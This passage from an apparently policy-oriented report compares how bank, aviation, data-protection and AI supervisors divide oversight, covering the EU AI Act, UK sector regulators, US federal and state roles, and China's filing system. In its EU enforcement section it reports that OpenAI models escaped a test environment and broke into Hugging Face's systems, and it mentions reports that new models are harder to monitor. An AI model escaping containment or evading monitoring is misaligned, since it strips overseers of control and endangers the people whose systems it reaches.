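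Other authorities helped only after the second crash. Most had relied on the FAA's original certification, so its mistake had spread around the world. But they had separate powers to object, which let some act before the FAA did. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the crash, followed by the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. European officials then reviewed the repaired aircraft themselves and let it return in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

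Congress changed the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and give members access to FAA advisers. Company supervisors face penalties for interfering with members' work. Manufacturers must disclose important information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of a critical design feature.

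The reform keeps delegation but tries to restore some of its independence. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found fewer opportunities for retaliation after Boeing reorganized the unit, but thought retaliation was still possible, for example through pay decisions. The agency has also kept adjusting how much it delegates. It took the final safety certification of individual 737 MAX aircraft back from Boeing in 2019 and returned part of that work in September 2025 so that its inspectors could spend more time watching production.

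### The one-stop-shop for data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives every member country its own data protection authority. Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with a lead authority, the authority in the country where it has its main European establishment. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

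The rule avoids conflicting orders and lets one decision protect users everywhere. It works as follows:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to raise reasoned objections.
3. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote.
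4. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

This is federated oversight with a joint board to settle disputes, but the other authorities can object only once there is a draft decision. In the early years, drafts came slowly. At the end of 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had about 145 staff and 27 open cross-border inquiries, many into some of the world's richest companies. In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of 164 major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The Commission disputed how the group had counted.

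One complaint took more than four and a half years to go through the steps. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Facebook was forcing users to agree to the use of their data for advertising. More than three years later, the Irish authority sent out a draft decision in which it accepted Facebook's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for a lack of transparency. Other authorities objected, the Board rejected the legal argument, and in January 2023 the Irish authority announced a fine of €210 million.

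Similar disputes raised a fine on WhatsApp from a proposed maximum of €50 million to €225 million, and led to a €1.2 billion fine on Meta where Ireland had proposed none. In the Facebook case, the Board also ordered the Irish authority to investigate further. The authority challenged the order in court as an attack on its independence and lost in January 2025.

Critics attribute the Irish data protection authority's slow investigations to a lack of will, because Ireland gets a great deal of tax revenue and many jobs from technology companies. The authority replies that the cases are new and difficult, and that companies will overturn hasty decisions in court. Either could explain the delays, and neither is easy to test. The authority has since grown and has issued most of the largest fines under the GDPR, which is evidence against a simple refusal to act. But extra staff would not have settled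 the disputes over what the law meant, since other authorities had read the same files and disagreed.

The rule does not apply when a company has no establishment in the EU. OpenAI had none in March 2023, when Italy's authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with new information and choices for users. Italy's authority could act quickly because it did not have to wait for another authority's draft decision, but its order protected only people in Italy. After OpenAI established itself in Ireland, the Irish authority became the lead authority for new cases.

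In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, lead authorities will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. They must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that disagreements can emerge before the investigation ends. The regulation addresses delay more directly than it addresses a shortage of investigators, and an understaffed authority may meet the deadline by investigating less thoroughly.

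### Capacity, will and mandate compared

The inquiries give enough detail to sort most of these cases by what the supervisor knew and what it could do. The sorting involves judgment, and several cases have more than one cause.

| Case | Did it recognise the danger? | Could it have acted? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSA and Northern Rock | Too late | Yes | Poor use of capacity |
| FSA and RBS | No, despite frequent contact | Largely | Understanding, then capacity |
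| OTS and Washington Mutual | Yes | Yes | Will |
| FDIC and Washington Mutual | Yes, with limited access | Only through a slow procedure | Mandate and will |
| FAA before the first crash | No | Yes | Capacity and independence |
| FAA after the first crash | Yes | Yes | Judgment or will |
| Irish authority's early cases | Partly | Yes, after long procedures | Disputed |

More variety would have helped most where the supervisor did not recognise the danger. The FAA might have questioned MCAS if it had employed more flight-control engineers. The OTS already knew of hundreds of faults at Washington Mutual and had formal powers it never used, so dividing the agency or doubling its staff would not have addressed the cause.

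A supervisor's capacity and its will to act also affect each other. A supervisor that does not want to find problems can hire few people, as the FSA did, and later inquiries will correctly report that it was short of staff. Conversely, an agency with few experts may hesitate to challenge a company that has hundreds. Governments that want to know whether a supervisor needs more staff should therefore look at how it handled the problems it had already found.

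In all three fields, firms had some influence over their supervisors. American banks could choose their supervisor and paid its fees, Boeing paid the engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf, and technology companies chose which country's regulator would lead their cases. Dividing supervision gave firms more ways to gain influence when they could choose among supervisors. Centralizing it removed that choice but left the single supervisor open to political pressure, as the FSA was.

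A second supervisor helped when it could see the evidence and act without the first one's consent. Foreign authorities could ground the 737 MAX on their own, and the European Data Protection Board could overrule Ireland's regulator once it had a draft decision. By contrast, the FDIC needed the OTS's permission even to examine the evidence. We therefore learn less about a system from the number of supervisors than from whether one of them can act on a danger that another has dismissed.

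Inquiries probably make failures of will look more common than they are. A supervisor's files record the warnings it ignored but not the dangers nobody noticed. Governments also order inquiries mainly after disasters, so an overstretched supervisor whose firms happen to stay out of trouble is rarely examined. The cases show that a supervisor with enough staff can still fail through lack of will, an inadequate mandate or poor understanding, but they cannot show how often understaffing is the cause.

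## How AI oversight is divided between authorities today

Most authorities that supervise AI are too new to have a track record like those of bank and aviation supervisors. Their design can still be judged by whether decisions are made at the same scale as the problem, a test that follows from the multi-scale law. For example, a fault in a model that thousands of organizations use needs a decision that reaches all of them, while a hospital's broken data feed needs a decision that fits that hospital.

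### Models and uses in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act separates oversight of AI models from oversight of AI systems, the products that use them. The AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of work. National authorities supervise most AI systems.

Each EU country must name at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates systems and penalizes companies, and one notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify some systems. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, market surveillance authorities can demand documents, data sets and source code, and anyone may complain to them. A country with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact.

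This division suits problems at either end of the scale. The Act has a procedure for the many problems in between, such as the hiring tool that marks down applicants with employment gaps in ten countries. If Austria's authority finds that the tool breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct it, and the provider must then do so throughout the EU. If the provider fails to do so, Austria restricts the tool at home and notifies the Commission and the other countries, which normally have three months to object. If nobody objects, the other countries must also restrict the tool. If somebody does, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether Austria was right.

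One authority's finding can protect people in every country, and authorities do not have to wait for a lead authority's draft, as they must in data protection. The procedure can take six months, which is acceptable for a hiring tool but far too long for a coding agent that is deleting databases. It has not had a real test on high-risk systems because the duties for them do not yet apply.

### What the amendments moved to the centre

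In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving the AI Office more of this work. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, Parliament and the member states adopted the changes in June 2026, and the Office's new powers took effect on 2 August.

The original Act gave the AI Office powers over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes these powers exclusive and extends them to systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. It also gives the Office power over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still oversee AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, along with certain systems that banks, police forces, border agencies and courts use.

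The table applies these rules to some familiar examples.

| AI system | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises an outside deployer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office | National authority |
| Coding agent from the company that built its model | AI Office | National authority |
| Hiring tool from the company that built its model | AI Office | National authority |
| Hiring tool that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
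| Triage tool that counts as a medical device | National authority | National authority |
| Credit model that a bank builds and uses | National financial supervisor | None, since the bank is the deployer |
| Grok, as part of X | AI Office | National authority |

Decisions about ChatGPT and Grok are now made at the same scale as the problem. The regulation also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so if another chatbot on a large platform started altering photographs to make people appear nude, one authority could act against its provider for the whole EU.

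Giving the two hiring tools different supervisors is harder to justify, because they could have the same fault and the same customers. Supervision depends on who built the model, not on how far the fault reaches. A complaint about the first tool may also involve two authorities, since the AI Office would examine the tool while a national authority examined the employer.

A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the Act cannot open its own case under that law. It has to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. The American deposit insurer was in a similar position when it needed another agency's permission to examine Washington Mutual. The similarity is only partial, because authorities that enforce other laws, such as data protection, keep their own powers to demand information.

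Supervision can also be divided within a central authority. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, which is enforced by a different team from the one that enforces the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments, in an analysis summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The amending regulation makes this harder because, according to its recitals, information collected under one law may be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

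The amendments also moved some work away from the general AI authorities. Rules for AI in machinery will now come mainly through machinery law, which is enforced by supervisors who know how a press or a harvester can injure someone.

### Staff and enforcement at the AI Office

The AI Office can demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 people just before these powers took effect. Uuk notes that the New York Times put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 people by October.

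The Commission sent its first information requests, on safety, security and copyright, to more than 30 companies on 1 September, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). The unit has little more than one member for each company. The FSA had four and a half people assigned to the Royal Bank of Scotland shortly before the bank failed, which later seemed far too few. The comparison is rough, because a model provider has fewer separate businesses than a global bank, and 30 requests about the same rules take less work than 30 different ones. Still, eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. In *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), AI Founders expects enforcement to depend on complaints until the team grows.

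The regulation requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but does not specify an amount. It lets the Office recover the full cost of a case from a company that has broken the rules, which would help fund large investigations but not routine checks that find nothing wrong.

Getting information has also been a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened separate channels for public complaints, for companies that build on others' models and for whistleblowers. The break-in also exposed a gap in the Commission's mandate, because the Act generally exempts testing before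 a model's release. The Commission may therefore have lacked clear power over the incident, even though central oversight should handle incidents that cross company boundaries.

By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter says the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to be able to check those claims. The reported enforcement so far consists of questions, so it does not yet show how well the Office can judge the answers.

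### Unfinished national authorities

A week before the deadline of 2 August 2025 in the European Commission's *Article 70*, 13 of the 27 member states had not announced their national authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to slow legislation, national politics and disputes over which body should get which powers. In France, for example, the division of powers reportedly took months to settle.

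According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026, 12 had done so partly or had proposals pending, and six had designated none. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) reports that Germany's law has applied since 29 July and gives the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, a central role.

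A country can name an authority without making clear who handles a case. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark among the nine because a 2025 law designated three market surveillance authorities. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. Both accounts can be right if the 2025 law does not cover the rules that took effect that month, such as the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

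The delays have also affected countries that were ready, because the common rules start everywhere on the same day. The amending regulation cites the late arrival of national authorities and missing technical standards as reasons for postponing the main high-risk duties. For uses such as credit scoring and hiring, the date moved by 16 months, to December 2027.

Countries have also chosen very different structures. Cyprus gave all AI oversight to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland named 15 existing bodies, and its government considered the country one of the few that were fully ready, according to Euronews (2025). A draft Dutch law would use ten sectoral authorities. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, welcomed Germany's decision to concentrate the work but wanted the government to build up capable authorities quickly (*KI-MIG*).

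Many more bodies have some part in enforcement than these designations suggest. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, counts the existing supervisors of products that may contain AI, from lifts to toys. It also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. Its list includes Greece's recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira, and most such bodies will probably see few AI cases.

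CMS argues that a single AI regulator is impossible because nobody can now regulate banks without regulating the AI they use. This is close to the argument from requisite variety, and it is a good reason to involve people who understand banking or lifts, but it does not require each authority to have its own AI specialists. CMS doubts that most of the authorities could interpret the source code they have the right to demand, and it expects some to read the Act differently. A shared pool of experts would help authorities interpret the code, and the Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts whom national authorities can consult for a fee. A board with one representative from each country is supposed to reduce differences in how authorities read the Act.

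### Financial supervisors and AI developers

Banks increasingly depend on a few model developers that financial supervisors do not oversee. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, could bring these developers under the supervisors' oversight. It lets the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a technology supplier as critical if many financial firms rely on it and could not easily replace it. They can then investigate the supplier, inspect it and issue recommendations.

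In November 2025, European regulators designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 said that specialist AI developers were likely to qualify in future, but they set no timetable.

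Designation would put oversight at the right scale for one problem. If a model that 500 banks use for customer service and programming stopped working, no single bank's supervisor could see or reduce the total exposure. A European overseer could see it, but its recommendations might carry less force than an order, and the banks would still be responsible for having a substitute ready.

It would also give a company such as OpenAI a second European supervisor with its own access to evidence, an arrangement that proved valuable in aviation. However, the supervisors could come into conflict. Before the AI Act became law, *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* (Clancy, 2024) reported a policymaker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the European Central Bank's rules on banks' models. The amendments reduce that risk by leaving financial supervisors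 in charge of banks' own high-risk systems.

### Sector regulators in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to challenge a decision, and asked existing regulators to apply them. The medicines regulator therefore oversees triage tools that count as medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees lenders' credit models. Four regulators whose work often overlaps coordinate through a forum, which cannot overrule any of them.

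Oversight by sector suits faults that arise in one sector. A financial supervisor that already knows a lender's business can more easily tell whether the lender's model or its application form caused a fault.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended the arrangement in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* reports that he called mandatory independent checks before release "counter-productive", because Britain depends on advanced American systems and should not make them harder to obtain. The argument has some force, since a company may delay its release in a medium-sized market that imposes its own tests. But it addresses access, not safety. Without mandatory checks of its own, Britain relies on those by American companies and authorities, as most countries relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. The government's AI Security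 Institute tests advanced models, but it depends on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release.

Critics have focused on the gaps between regulated sectors. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, argued that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had little or no regulation through which the principles could be applied. Equality and data protection law apply to hiring tools, but no regulator supervises recruitment as the Financial Conduct Authority supervises lending.

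A scandal over images created by Grok exposed another gap in oversight in early 2026. Ofcom, the communications regulator, investigated X under the Online Safety Act because users were sharing the images on the platform. It said it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, because the Act did not cover every kind of chatbot. The Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation into the use of people's data. The government promised to close the gap by extending the Act to all chatbots.

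Enforcement by individual regulators shows the same pattern. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the operator of a "nudification" website £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, a failure covered by the law Ofcom enforces. The fine was not for making the images. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the £10 million the government had offered regulators to prepare for AI was "clearly insufficient". The government publishes no combined figure for how often sector regulators find faults in AI systems.

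### Federal and state authorities in the United States

The United States divides AI oversight by sector and by state, and in 2026 the White House also took a direct role in the release of the most advanced models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the government used export controls to force the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these two actions together amount to licensing in practice, although the order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

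A national government is a suitable level for judging whether a model could help attackers break into power grids or banks, because the danger crosses state borders and sectors. Export controls are a poor tool for this. They are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they offer no graded response to a model that is dangerous in one use and harmless in many others. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework, which leaves outsiders unable to judge its results.

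Other federal bodies have narrower roles. The FDA authorizes medical devices, bank supervisors examine banks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues deceptive or unfair business practices in most industries. In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases against companies accused of using AI to deceive customers or making false claims about AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee looks across sectors, but according to PYMNTS's *AI Oversight Enters a Crucial Summer of Deadlines* (2026), it can advise but not write or enforce rules.

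PYMNTS also describes a case that no sector agency could easily handle alone, in which an AI agent buys something for a customer. The transaction may pass through a model developer, a shopping platform, an identity service, a digital wallet, a merchant, a payment processor and a card issuer, and each may hold only part of the record. If the agent buys the wrong thing, an investigator has to combine records from companies with different supervisors, much as Janssen's overseers would have to do with the agents in a financial firm.

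States have regulated some of what Congress has not. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 measures on AI, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. State attorneys general also apply older laws to AI. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its AI lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general's office was well placed to handle such a case because it could examine one lender's records in detail and require that lender to change its practices.

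California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. Few companies would build a separate model for California, so the state's law affects users everywhere. Starting in 2027, the office is due to publish annual summaries of the incidents, which should provide some of the first official figures on them.

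Whether the federal government should override state AI laws has been in dispute since 2025. Supporters of an override argue that 50 sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and that one state should not decide for the rest. Opponents reply that an override without a strong federal law would leave many harms with no regulator. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on judges and Congress.

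Under the test of scale, each side gets part of what it wants. A single rule for how developers test and secure a model makes sense, because the same model serves every state. Rules for how landlords, insurers and employers use AI can differ by state, since states already regulate much of what these businesses do. A broad federal override would remove both kinds of state law and require a federal body able to do the work the states had been doing. Mills reports that in September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

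### AI inside federal agencies

Oversight of the American government's own use of AI comes closer to a working federation. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires every agency to have a chief AI officer. The largest agencies must also have an AI governance board chaired by their deputy head. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the common rules and leads a council of the chief AI officers.

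For a high-impact use of AI, such as helping decide who receives a benefit, the agency has to test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. The agency must also give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. If it cannot meet these requirements, it has to stop using the system for that purpose. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after a written assessment of the particular system, but has to track the waivers and report them to OMB.

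This division of authority matches decisions to problems fairly well. The Department of Veterans Affairs makes decisions about tools in its own hospitals, while OMB sets minimum requirements for all agencies and learns from waivers where its rules do not fit. However, agencies judge their own compliance. An officer who wants the agency to adopt AI quickly, which the memorandum also requires, has a reason to classify a use as low-impact.

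The available audits mostly cover whether agencies know and report which AI they use. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information on each AI use in their inventories. In the 2025 inventory, most deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. OMB cannot tell from the inventory whether an agency with missing information skipped the tests or failed to report them. Neither audit measured whether the boards had prevented any harm.

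The agencies' independence also has limits. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all of them to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use. A federal judge suspended the order the following month. Because the president has authority over the agencies, the arrangement is legally closer to delegation, even if officers and boards make most of the decisions.

### Central filings and local enforcement in China

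China combines detailed central rules with a large local apparatus. Its main regulator for public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also controls online content. In 2023 the CAC and six other national bodies issued rules for generative AI services open to the public. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it launches.

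To file a model, a provider tests it and submits the results to the CAC's office in its province, which reviews them and passes the case to the national CAC. The tests follow a 2024 technical standard, which requires that at least 90% of answers to a sample of 1,000 questions be acceptable and that the model refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. If an application only connects to a model already on file, its provider can usually register it with the local office instead.

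By the end of 2024, 302 services in China had completed the national filing and 105 applications had registered locally. This division closely fits the test of scale, since the national authority reviews the model that many products share and local offices handle the individual products. It resembles the EU's split between models and uses, except that Chinese authorities review the service before the public can use it.

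Local offices also enforce the rules. In 2024, a district office in Chongqing ordered a company to stop offering ChatGPT through its website without the required assessment. Sector regulators add their own requirements, so a triage tool that counts as a medical device needs approval from the medical products authorities. The 2023 rules do not apply to AI that an organization uses only internally, so they do not cover most of what a company's coding agents do.

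The national CAC can direct local offices and run nationwide campaigns, so the system is delegated rather than federated. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, authorities acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign shows that a central order can set many local offices to work on the same problem at once. The figures do not measure whether harm fell, and a local office under pressure to report results may prefer cases that are easy to count.

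The essential variable also differs from the one in most arguments about AI safety. The standard's first category of unacceptable answers is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes criticism that other countries protect. A model can therefore pass the Chinese filing by reliably avoiding political subjects, and passing is little evidence of whether a bank or a hospital could depend on it. Many provinces also compete to attract AI companies, which gives their officials a reason to be lenient with a promising local firm, as American state examiners were with local banks. The national review limits this leniency for models, but it offers less protection for the many applications that only a local office reviews.
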